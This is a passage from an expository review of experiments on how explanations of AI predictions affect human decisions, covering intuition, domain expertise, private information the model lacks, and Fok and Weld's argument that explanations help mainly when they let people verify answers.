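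Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so their experiment shows that intuition affects how people respond to explanations, not that explanations improve decisions. The 7-point difference could even reflect a loss of accuracy. In both of those rows, the model gave the answer that participants' intuition favoured. If that intuition was right, people who disagreed with the model because of its strange reasons rejected correct answers.

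## How do people use what they know to overrule a model?

In the income experiment with invented predictions, participants mostly followed the model when it gave the answer they already expected. Agreement rates can't show why people disagree with a model, or whether they are right to. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they decided.

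The researchers chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers. Half read census profiles, which listed attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from the same five that Liu and colleagues had used. After five practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 in a new order, this time thinking aloud, with a model's prediction and an explanation. Participants often didn't notice that the cases were repeats.

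Eight of the 16 cases came with feature-based explanations, shown as bars or coloured words. The other eight each came with the two most similar cases from the training data, including the model's answers and the true answers. Valerie Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so it was right on only 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%), compared with 80.8% of ordinary test cases for incomes and 75.4% for biographies.

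### Three routes to overruling

The simplest way participants overruled the model was by relying on their own strong view of the outcome. One participant ignored the model's prediction about a truck driver because they thought that truck drivers who haul private goods earn a lot for doing a tough job. The participant was using general knowledge about the occupation, not private information about the driver. People with a weaker view studied the explanation more closely, and usually deferred to the model if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it. Another participant spent a long time on the explanation's bars for someone in an unfamiliar occupation, then accepted the prediction because nothing in them seemed unbelievable.

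People also overruled the model when they disagreed with how it used the features. The theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues predicts this, but the objections were often subtler than their examples. In the biography of an "adjunct clinical lecturer", the model had used "university" but not "adjunct", and a participant took this as a sign that the person wasn't really a professor. With example-based explanations, people used similar knowledge to judge whether the examples were comparable. One participant correctly rejected the answer "teacher" because the biography and both examples mentioned sophisticated art venues, and both examples were of professors.

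The third route was to notice signs that the model was unreliable on this case. The clearest sign was that it had been wrong about the similar examples. One participant said its predictions for them were "completely off from the actual income". Participants with machine-learning experience also had general doubts about models, for instance that they might be biased about gender or handle unusual biographies badly. Unlike the other two routes, this one requires very little knowledge of incomes or professions.

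### Accuracy with features and with examples

Working alone, participants judged 61.1% of the income cases and 60.0% of the biography cases correctly. With feature-based explanations they reached 60.6% and 64.4%, and with examples they reached 71.1% and 71.2%. The examples produced complementary performance on these cases, while the feature-based explanations left accuracy close to what participants achieved alone.

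Valerie Chen and colleagues treat these statistics as exploratory because only 13 people did each task. The gain from examples over working alone had a p-value of 0.07 in the income task and 0.04 in the biography task. No one in the study saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell what either kind of explanation added to the prediction.

The following table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct, split by whether the model was right and whether the participant had been right when working alone. Each figure comes from only 14 to 25 decisions, except those in the row where both were right.

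| Model | Person alone | Income, features | Income, examples | Biographies, features | Biographies, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 42.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 75.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.0 | 28.6 | 9.1 | 21.1 |
| Right | Right | 91.7 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70.6 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 58.3 |

When people had the right answer on their own and the model was wrong, those given feature-based explanations gave up their answer more than half the time. This happened eight times in the income task. In five of those cases, the participant admitted to having a weak view of the outcome, and in the other three, the participant agreed with the explanation but had considered only some of the attributes. It happened ten times in the biography task, including four cases where the participant disagreed with the highlights but still accepted the prediction. One participant complained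 that the highlights made them "think less".

Combining the first two rows shows how often people were right when the model was wrong (q0 in the earlier formula). For incomes, this was 41% when they worked alone, 38% with examples and 18% with features. For biographies, it was 47%, 49% and 23%. The examples allowed people to accept many more of the model's correct answers while still catching about as many of its errors as they did alone. Seeing the prediction without an explanation might have pulled people towards the wrong answers at least as strongly as the features did.

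The complementary performance also depended on the model being wrong in a large share of the cases. If people had responded the same way to an ordinary mix of cases, joint accuracy with examples would, by the formula, have been about 81% for incomes and 76% for biographies, almost exactly the model's own accuracy. With features, it would have been about 73% for both tasks. Examples would still be the better display, but there would be no clear reason to keep a person involved.

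### Why the examples worked

Much of the advantage of showing examples seems to have come from signs that the model was unreliable. Valerie Chen and colleagues counted the decisions in which the model had been wrong about both examples shown. There were 23 among the 78 decisions where its current answer was also wrong, and none among the 130 where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong.

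This sign was so reliable that a person could have used it without knowing anything about incomes. Someone who chose the opposite of the model's income prediction whenever the model had been wrong about both examples, and accepted the prediction otherwise, would have scored 75%. The participants, who did know something about incomes, scored 71%. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem covers only explanations computed from the model, and the examples included true answers. But it makes the study weaker evidence that examples work by drawing on human knowledge.

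However, participants did more than copy the true answers. Copying the nearest example's true answer would have given them 63% accuracy on incomes and 60% on biographies. Some also learned from the examples. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist, then noticed that an organisation in it also appeared in one of the examples, worked out that the organisation had to do with teaching, and switched to "teacher".

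The feature-based explanations also contained a warning, since nearly balanced features mean a small margin, but hardly anyone used it. Valerie Chen and colleagues counted an explanation as nearly balanced if the difference between the features for and against the answer was among the smallest quarter. The features were nearly balanced for 41 of the 78 wrong predictions, compared with 23 of the 130 right ones. So near-balance accompanied more of the model's errors than a pair of wrong examples did, though with some false alarms. Yet participants corrected only 9 of those 41 errors, about the same proportion as when the features weren't nearly balanced. Although most of these participants had experience with machine learning, few mentioned the balance.

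People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them. Eleven people preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features were more accurate with examples.

Other experiments somewhat support the idea that examples help by revealing reasons for doubt. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared heatmaps, similar examples and concept-based explanations in a mushroom-picking task, with different participants seeing each kind. Similar examples improved decisions the most overall, and all the explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a specific classification.

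### Does more knowledge bring more benefit?

If explanations help by bringing out what people know, people who know more might benefit more, though people who know less also have more room to improve. In the think-aloud study, the five participants who did worst on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Part of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose these five for their low scores. They would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

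Having knowledge the model lacks may matter more than having a lot of knowledge. The more often participants' unaided answers matched the model's, the less accurate participants tended to be with feature-based explanations (r = −0.34 on the income task and −0.41 on the biography task). Someone who would have given the same answer as the model has little reason to object when it is wrong. But with 13 people per task, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

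A larger study varied the task instead of the people. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 participants predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: how important each attribute was, how much each contributed to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

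In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Many of the explanations did none of these things on the forest task. On the reoffending task, showing each attribute's contribution achieved more of these aims, but counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree. A follow-up with three experiments, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing contributions still worked better on the familiar task when the model was complex.

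We would expect this if people need some intuition to use a feature-based explanation. But two tasks about different subjects probably differ in more than familiarity, and Wang and Yin measured knowledge by people's own impression of how much they knew. Crowdworkers may feel they understand crime, but those in Liu and colleagues' recidivism tasks did only a little better than guessing. Feeling knowledgeable could make people engage with an explanation even when their knowledge is poor.

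The examples helped people less in Wang and Yin's experiments than in the think-aloud study. Valerie Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Wang and Yin chose only examples that the model had classified correctly, always one from each class. People could not learn from these that the model made mistakes on similar cases, and the examples may also have been less similar to the case being judged.

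*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) varied familiarity more cleanly. Its 96 participants saw an AI's classifications of handwritten digits, explained with examples, in either familiar numerals or those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity affected how long people took, how correct they thought the classifications were and how helpful they found the explanations, and these effects depended on whether the classification was right. This is good evidence that people understand the same kind of explanation differently when they know the subject, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions with it.

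### Quiz experts and novices

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compared quiz enthusiasts with crowdworkers, two groups that clearly differed in what they knew. Both played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question reveals its clues word by word, from the hardest to the easiest. Players can interrupt at any point, winning 10 points for a right answer and losing 5 for a wrong one. Excluding people who had answered very few questions left 30 enthusiasts, who had answered 1,983 questions between them, and 30 crowdworkers, who had answered 600.

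A model updated its guesses every four words. The software could show players a ranked list of these guesses with scores, highlights on the words in the question that mattered most to the top guess, and passages from similar training texts. It switched each of these on or off at random, so players saw all eight combinations, including no help.

The highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, while the passages were the most useful for novices. Highlights don't reveal an answer, so they mainly help someone who can work it out from the right clue. The passages appeared under the name of the model's top guess, so novices may have benefited partly from seeing the prediction.

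Without help, novices interrupted the question much later than experts. With help, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate, and Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the novices trusted the model too much. The explanations affected experts' accuracy less, possibly because experts were more confident in their own guesses. With the explanations, experts got more answers right early in the question without interrupting significantly earlier overall. But the groups differed in more than knowledge, since the experts competed against one another and could win prizes, while the novices played alone for pay.

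A passage helped some experts on one question and seems to have confused some on another. The first question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a passage about Henry David Thoreau's refusal correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before half of the question had appeared. The earliest expert to answer correctly without the passage needed 72% of it. The other question asked who wrote a book whose preface, by Andreas Osiander, was called "Ad Lectorem". The model correctly guessed Copernicus, and the passage said that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, although the passage strongly supported it. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the "not" confused them.

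### Measured expertise and professional judgement

Self-reported knowledge is unreliable, so Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, classified their 136 participants as experts or non-experts by having them identify six birds without help. Participants then identified 12 more birds, each time answering before they saw the AI's answer with either a verbal description or three similar photographs.

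*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises a bird-identification experiment in which wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts. The AI was right on half of the birds, and the explanations were wrong for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. One explanation mentioned a Cerulean Warbler's grey head, which the species doesn't have. A birdwatcher might recognise the mistake, but a beginner could only compare the description with the photograph.

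That finding suggests that knowledge protects people from bad explanations. Morrison and colleagues couldn't test whether experts also gain more from good ones, because they had no group that saw only predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also describes a follow-up study on architectural styles, in which wrong explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. Wrong explanations can therefore damage the knowledge people need to catch later mistakes.

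Much of the research in professional settings concerns trust rather than how much explanations improve accuracy. Morrison and colleagues report that Dikmen and Burns, who studied lending decisions made with an imperfect AI, argued that people with more domain knowledge trusted the AI less. Calisto and colleagues tested radiologists with different amounts of experience in mammography, but varied how assertively the explanations were worded. Valerie Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further themselves.

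Trusting a model less helps only when the model is wrong often enough or people can tell which of its answers to distrust. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that professional forecasters relied less on algorithms than laypeople did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. The forecasters presumably knew more about forecasting, but they would have done better to rely more on the algorithms.

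### Confidence without better judgement

Confident intuition also misled people in the think-aloud study. When participants had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they still answered incorrectly in 10 of 35 decisions with feature-based explanations and 16 of 42 with examples. Most participants in this situation said their intuition disagreed with the model. Examples may therefore have made people somewhat more stubborn as well as better at resisting the model's errors, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

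The feature-based explanations also led participants to switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 of 95 decisions, even though the model agreed with the answer they had reached alone. They switched mainly because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of an attribute. But a model can easily be right while giving one attribute slightly too much weight. People who look for something to disagree with will often find it, especially when the display puts a number on every attribute.

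An experiment with tutors separates expert status from skill at the task more clearly. In *AI Knows Best?*, Eason Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of ability. Two experienced tutors had labelled the answers, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements. All participants first had the same training on effective praise, then judged 20 cases in each of five conditions: without AI, with only a label from GPT-4, and with the label plus written reasons, highlights or both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

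The tutors had more experience, but without AI they were no more accurate than the crowdworkers (69.6% compared with 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance). They still rejected the AI's advice more often when participants saw only its label. Tutors rejected 20.6% of the AI's right answers, compared with 13.4% for crowdworkers, and accepted 66.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 75.5%.

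The tutors' scepticism helped them when the model was wrong, but the model was right four times as often. Compared with the crowdworkers, they lost about 5.8 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting more correct advice and gained about 1.9 by rejecting more wrong advice, which left them 3.9 points less accurate overall. If both groups kept behaving this way, the tutors would be more accurate than the crowdworkers only with a model that was less than about 57% accurate.

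The written reasons made tutors behave much like the crowdworkers who had seen only the label. Tutors accepted 84.4% of the model's right answers and 75.0% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6%, but the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 13 points to 9, so the reasons made them more willing to agree with the model but no better at judging its answers. Across all participants, neither the reasons nor the highlights had a significant effect on accuracy.

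Tutors also took longer when they saw the reasons, averaging 10.3 seconds per case compared with 5.9 seconds with the label alone. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers said they wanted different support from AI depending on their expertise, since a detailed explanation can slow down an expert while a brief one gives a trainee too little guidance. The tutors' results suggest that designers should not use job title to choose between detailed and brief explanations, because a trained tutor may be no better than a beginner at the judgement the software is meant to support. A short test of that judgement without AI would be a better guide.

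## Does it help when the person has facts the model lacks?

The tutors and crowdworkers read the same sentences as GPT-4, so they could improve on its labels only by judging those sentences better. In other decisions, people also have information the AI lacks. An AI may receive only the pixels of a scan, while the radiologist can talk to the patient and look up the medical records. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call a difference in the information available to the person and the AI information asymmetry, and a difference in how well they process information capability asymmetry.

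A better model can match a radiologist's reading of a scan, but it can't use what was said in a conversation unless it receives that information. Researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies this distinction to that finding. An algorithm can be more accurate on average and still lack something the expert knows, so the useful question is whether the expert's judgement would improve the best algorithm available. The expert loses this advantage once someone gives the model the missing facts. In the used-car study, for example, the model could already use both the photographs and the technical data.

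People with private information mainly need an explanation to show whether the model used their fact. People who are better at reading an input they share with the model already know that the model had it, and need the explanation to help them judge whether the model read it correctly.

### Counting a fact once

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the price of a used car is reasonable. On the test drive, the shopper hears the gearbox grinding, a noise that is four times likelier in an overpriced car than in a reasonably priced one. If the model knew nothing about the noise, the shopper can update its answer with Bayes' rule:

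new odds = model's odds × P(noise | reasonable) / P(noise | overpriced) = (0.7 / 0.3) × 1/4 ≈ 0.58.

Odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of 0.58/1.58, or about 37%. The shopper should overrule the model.

Now suppose the seller mentioned the noise in the listing and the model took it into account. Without the noise, the model's estimate would have been about 90%, so its 70% already reflects the noise. A shopper who lowers the figure again to 37% counts the noise twice and will reject an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

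An explanation that lists the inputs behind the answer can prevent this mistake. The shopper doesn't need to check the exact weight the model gave the noise, though the accuracy of the 70% depends on that weight. If the model had used the noise in half of such cases and the shopper couldn't tell which, the shopper could do no better than accept every answer and be right about 53% of the time. With the explanation, the shopper could overrule the model when it hadn't used the noise, accept its answer otherwise, and be right about 67% of the time.

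That large benefit depends on the shopper not already knowing what the model had seen. If a model always receives the same few columns of a table, people can learn what it lacks from a single sentence at the start. Explanations of individual answers are more useful when the inputs vary, as they do with free text or incomplete medical records.

A list of the model's inputs can also make a fact look more novel than it is. High mileage often goes with a worn gearbox, so a model that uses mileage has already partly allowed for the noise, even though the noise isn't an input. If, among cars with the same mileage, the noise is only twice as likely in overpriced ones, the probability falls to 54%, and the shopper should still accept the model's answer. The explanation would correctly leave out the noise, but a shopper who therefore applied the full factor of four would wrongly overrule the model.

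Amin and colleagues' model of double counting centers on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, people benefit from the AI even if they ignore the overlap completely. An explanation that prevents double counting should therefore matter more when the person and the AI share much of their evidence. Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, so a more capable AI doesn't by itself remove the risk of double counting.

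Even with a perfect list of inputs, the shopper needs to know more. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) point out in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* that an AI's explanation can't account for a person's side information, so the person has to learn what that information implies about the AI's performance. In the example, the shopper had to know that the noise was four times as likely in an overpriced car.

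### A missing attribute that hardly mattered

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave some participants information that a model lacked. The 72 crowdworkers used eight census attributes to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For half of them, the researchers withheld marital status, the most important attribute, from the model. They told these participants about the omission and labelled the attribute "extra information for you". They also showed everyone how often people with each attribute value earned more than $50,000, so participants had some idea of what marital status implied about income.

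After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, first making a prediction and then choosing whether to keep it or use the model's. Having the extra fact didn't detectably change how often people chose the model's prediction (p = 0.79) or improve their final accuracy relative to the model's. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

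Knowing the person's marital status was probably worth very little, since on ordinary test cases the model was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it. Age, working hours and the other attributes presumably carried much of the same information. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) similarly withheld the features that best predicted price on their own in a house-price task. But a feature that predicts well on its own can still be redundant alongside the others. To give people a real advantage, experimenters should withhold the features whose removal most reduces the model's accuracy.

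Neither the extra information nor an explanation produced a gain in this study. The researchers tested feature-based explanations separately on nine more people and detected no effect on trust or accuracy, but the sample is too small to rule one out. These participants also had the complete model, so the study did not test whether an explanation helps people use a fact that the model lacks.

### Photographs that only people could see

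The experiment on house prices by Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues gave people more useful information. The model estimated prices in southern California from the street, city, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these details, and about half also saw a photograph of each house. For each of 15 houses, participants estimated the price, saw the model's estimate with a range showing its uncertainty, and gave a final answer. The analysis included 101 people. The table shows their average errors in dollars.

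| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| Person with the model | 160,095 | 148,009 |
| Model alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |

When people could see photographs, they and the model did better together than either did alone, and the improvement over the model alone was statistically significant. The improvement was small without photographs and could easily have been chance. Nobody saw an explanation of the model's estimates, so the benefit came from the photographs.

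The photographs reduced people's errors by about $51,000 when they worked alone, but by only $12,000 when they had the model's estimate. Some of what people learned from a photograph must have already been reflected in the model's estimate. For example, a photograph of a large house in a smart street suggests a high price, but the model's inputs already included the floor area and the street.

Participants also did not make full use of the photographs. If those with photographs had always kept the more accurate estimate, their own or the model's, their average error would have been $101,110, about $62,000 below the model's. They captured 45% of this potential improvement, while the group without photographs captured 34% of a smaller one. But they lost almost $13,000 of that gain by making some of the model's estimates worse, which left a net gain of about $15,000.

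Explanations might help recover some of this loss. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022), the first report of the experiment, suggests that showing feature importance could help people find out whether their information is unique or already taken into account by the AI. Participants knew that the model hadn't seen the photographs, but they didn't know how much it had added for floor area. They might have needed to know this to avoid adding more because a house looked big. The experiment did not test this suggestion.

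### Adjusting every forecast by the same amount

Even people who know what the model lacks may use their information badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit that they call naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something useful about the case:

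final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction, with w constant.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows about a promotion for one of them and correctly expects 150. The manager has no such information about the other and guesses 130, but sales turn out to be 100. If the manager averages their own forecast with the algorithm's for each product, the final forecasts are 125 and 115. The manager has followed the algorithm too closely on the product with the promotion and not closely enough on the other.

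Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong ran an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products. They confirmed that people are biased towards this habit and found that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they tested feature transparency, which shows people what information the algorithm uses even if its workings remain a black box. This helped people decide when and how to depart from the algorithm, and reduced prediction error by 25%.

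Here the gain came from telling people about the algorithm, not from giving them more facts about the products. This is the best evidence among these experiments that an explanation can help people with private information. It also resembles the gearbox example, because people could benefit without checking any weights. But feature transparency is much simpler than most explanations researchers have tested. For an algorithm with fixed inputs, it could be a short list shown once.

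A third experiment discouraged people from averaging at all. It encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced prediction error by 34%. The manager, for example, would add 50 units for the promotion and leave the other forecast alone. So even when people know what information the algorithm used, they may still need help calculating how to combine its prediction with what they know.

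### Professionals with information of their own

In practice, radiologists often have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists with and without such contextual information, and with and without AI predictions. The contextual information improved their performance on average, as extra information did in the house-price experiment, but the AI predictions did not.

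The abstract of the 2023 version, which Marginal Revolution quoted in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the lack of benefit from AI to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they didn't account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

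An explanation that only listed the AI's inputs would do little about this correlation, because the radiologist already knows that the AI has seen the scan. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the radiologist would need to know that the AI's answer came from the same shadow on the lung that they had already noticed. A heatmap might show this, although the clinicians who saw heatmaps from biased models did not make much use of them.

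Explanations may do even less to correct people's overconfidence in themselves. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. An explanation of the AI's answer doesn't directly show people how good their own information is. The best policy the researchers found automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones together with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added negligible benefit beyond automating the confident cases.

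### Testing whether people know something a model lacks

Before designing an explanation, a hospital could find out whether its doctors have any knowledge that its model lacks. Comparing the doctors' average accuracy with the model's wouldn't show whether they do.

A better test uses pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and only one patient in each pair has the disease. A model that relies only on the recorded data must give both patients the same answer. If a doctor can pick out the sick patient in 65 of the pairs, the doctor almost certainly knows something that the data don't include, since someone guessing would do this well only about 0.2% of the time.

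Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a general test of whether experts' predictions are still related to the outcomes after accounting for the recorded data. They applied it to physicians' decisions in emergency-room triage and found that these contained information missing from the recorded data, even though an existing screening tool was arguably more accurate. This is useful field evidence because the physicians were treating real patients and could observe and talk to them. However, it does not show that an explanation would have helped the physicians contribute this information.

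Two patients rarely have exactly the same data, and two X-rays never do. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a chosen class of models. Let X be the inputs, Y the true outcome and f any model in the class. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every such f,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

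where α is a small number. In other words, no model in the class has much success at telling which cases within the group have which outcome. The researchers then check whether a person's predictions, Ŷ, do vary with the outcome inside the group. If so, a simple formula that predicts Y from Ŷ can improve on every model in the class. Its mean squared error satisfies

error of the formula ≤ error of f − 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α,

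with the covariance measured within the group. The factor of 4 arises because fitting a straight line to Ŷ reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ), and the variance of a prediction between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were about as good as the models at detecting a collapsed lung. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight models classified every patient as having the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have it, but missed 7% to 27% of those who did.

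The researchers say that radiologists outperformed the models on this group, but they measured performance by correlation with the truth, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models were right about 106 of them. Two of the radiologists were right about 107, and the third about 97. Replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would therefore have given either one more correct answer or nine fewer. The radiologists' opinions were still informative. If the radiologist who cleared 43% of the healthy patients said that a patient was healthy, the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49%, which could matter a great deal when deciding whom to examine again.

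These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they contributed by reading the same images differently, not by knowing private facts about the patients. Passing the test therefore doesn't establish that people have private information. They may be using a rule that no model in the chosen class can represent, though this becomes less likely as the class gets broader. The study also used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the true answer, so some of the apparent skill may reflect habits that radiologists share.

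In another of their tests, people saw photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models had only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was 72.2% accurate, while the most accurate set of participants reached 67.3%. Yet within every set of photographs that the models couldn't tell apart, people's guesses helped predict the outcome.

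Alur, Raghavan and Shah use such results to have software combine the two sources. The software learns from past cases how much weight to give a person's opinion in each group. This method doesn't require showing people an explanation, and it doesn't rely on them to weight their own knowledge correctly. However, it needs a record of past opinions and outcomes, and it can't be used to work out how much to adjust for a fact that has never come up, such as an unusual noise from a gearbox.

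## Must people be able to check the model's answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them check whether the model's answer is right. They care much less about whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A justification that software generates afterwards is enough, provided that a person can use it to confirm the answer.

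Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions about individual cases. They accept that explanations of a model's reasoning can help people debug a model or judge whether it will generalise. The crowdworkers who rejected a classifier for relying on the word "Posting" therefore do not contradict their claim.

### Slow to find, quick to check

The paper's main example is a model that determines whether any path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. If the answer is yes, the model also draws the path. A person can then confirm the answer by tracing the path and checking that it never crosses a wall, instead of having to trust the model or solve the maze themselves.

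Fok and Weld compare the path through a maze to a certificate, which in computer science is extra information that makes a solution quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one requires looking at each link only once. Mazes are far easier for a computer, but for a person there is a similar gap between finding a solution and checking it. Someone searching a maze of 50 by 50 squares might have to visit all 2,500, while someone checking a path needs to look only at the squares on it.

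Checking the model's path can prove that the maze has a solution, but not that it has none. If the path crosses a wall, a legal path may still exist, so the person has to search the maze to find out.

A small change to the question can also make the same drawing useless. If the person must say which of three exits is closest to the entrance, a path to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this problem, but this would only let the person compare the three lengths. To confirm that each path was the shortest, the person would have to look for shortcuts, so they would have to trust part of the explanation to use the rest.

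Simple arithmetic shows when checking saves time. Suppose a person checks every answer and solves the case from scratch only when the check fails. If checking takes a fraction c of the time that solving takes, and the model's accuracy is a, the average time per case is

c + (1 − a),

measured in units of the time needed to solve one case. This is less than 1 only if c < a. With a model that is right 80% of the time, checking saves time if it takes less than 80% as long as solving. With a model that is right 10% of the time, it must take less than 10% as long.

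### A quoted passage and a film review

Suppose someone asks for Albert Einstein's birthplace, and a model answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that says so. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading only that sentence. Now suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects. The reviewer then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The reader can see that the highlighted words are positive, but has to read the rest of the review to check the model's classification.

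Both displays highlight text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether people can check the answer. Fok and Weld believe that feature-based explanations usually fail for one of two reasons. The model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so nothing alerts the reader to the error and q0 stays low. Or the model may be right for a bad reason, so the reader may reject a correct answer, which lowers q1. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

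They allow for exceptions when the flaw is obvious, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But clinicians kept following biased models even when heatmaps highlighted bone, which suggests the flaw would have to be very obvious.

### Grading decisions when chance plays a part

People can't check some answers at the time of the decision, however good the explanation is. Suppose 70% of defendants with a certain record don't reoffend. The best prediction for each of them is that they won't, and it will be wrong for 30%. No explanation based on that record can show which 30%, because all of these defendants have the same record. A judge could at most confirm that 70% is the right figure.

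Chance also affects what counts as appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld call the strict definition outcome-graded reliance, because it depends on whether the model turns out to be right. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and a lender relies on a model's prediction that both will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, the lender's reliance was, by this definition, appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second.

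Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should accept the model's answer when they can expect it to be more accurate than their own. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the model's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The best strategy for using a model's advice depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only their own track record and the model's should always follow the better one, which can't produce complementary performance. Someone who also looks at the case can do better, like a photographer overriding the camera's automatic exposure in snow. Another person might learn that a model's positive answers are nearly always right and examine only the negative ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely improves on such strategies unless it helps the person verify the model's answer.

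They also show that perfect outcome-graded reliance can accompany very different results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories, and on their own they are right 80% and 50% of the time. A model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see whether it is. They accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so their accuracies are

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

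Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

Both people follow the model exactly when they should, yet Avery is 27 points more accurate. The example also shows how much verification could help, since even a model that is nearly always wrong makes both people more accurate. In the earlier formula, perfect verification makes q1 equal to 1, so a person and the model together can never do worse than the model alone.

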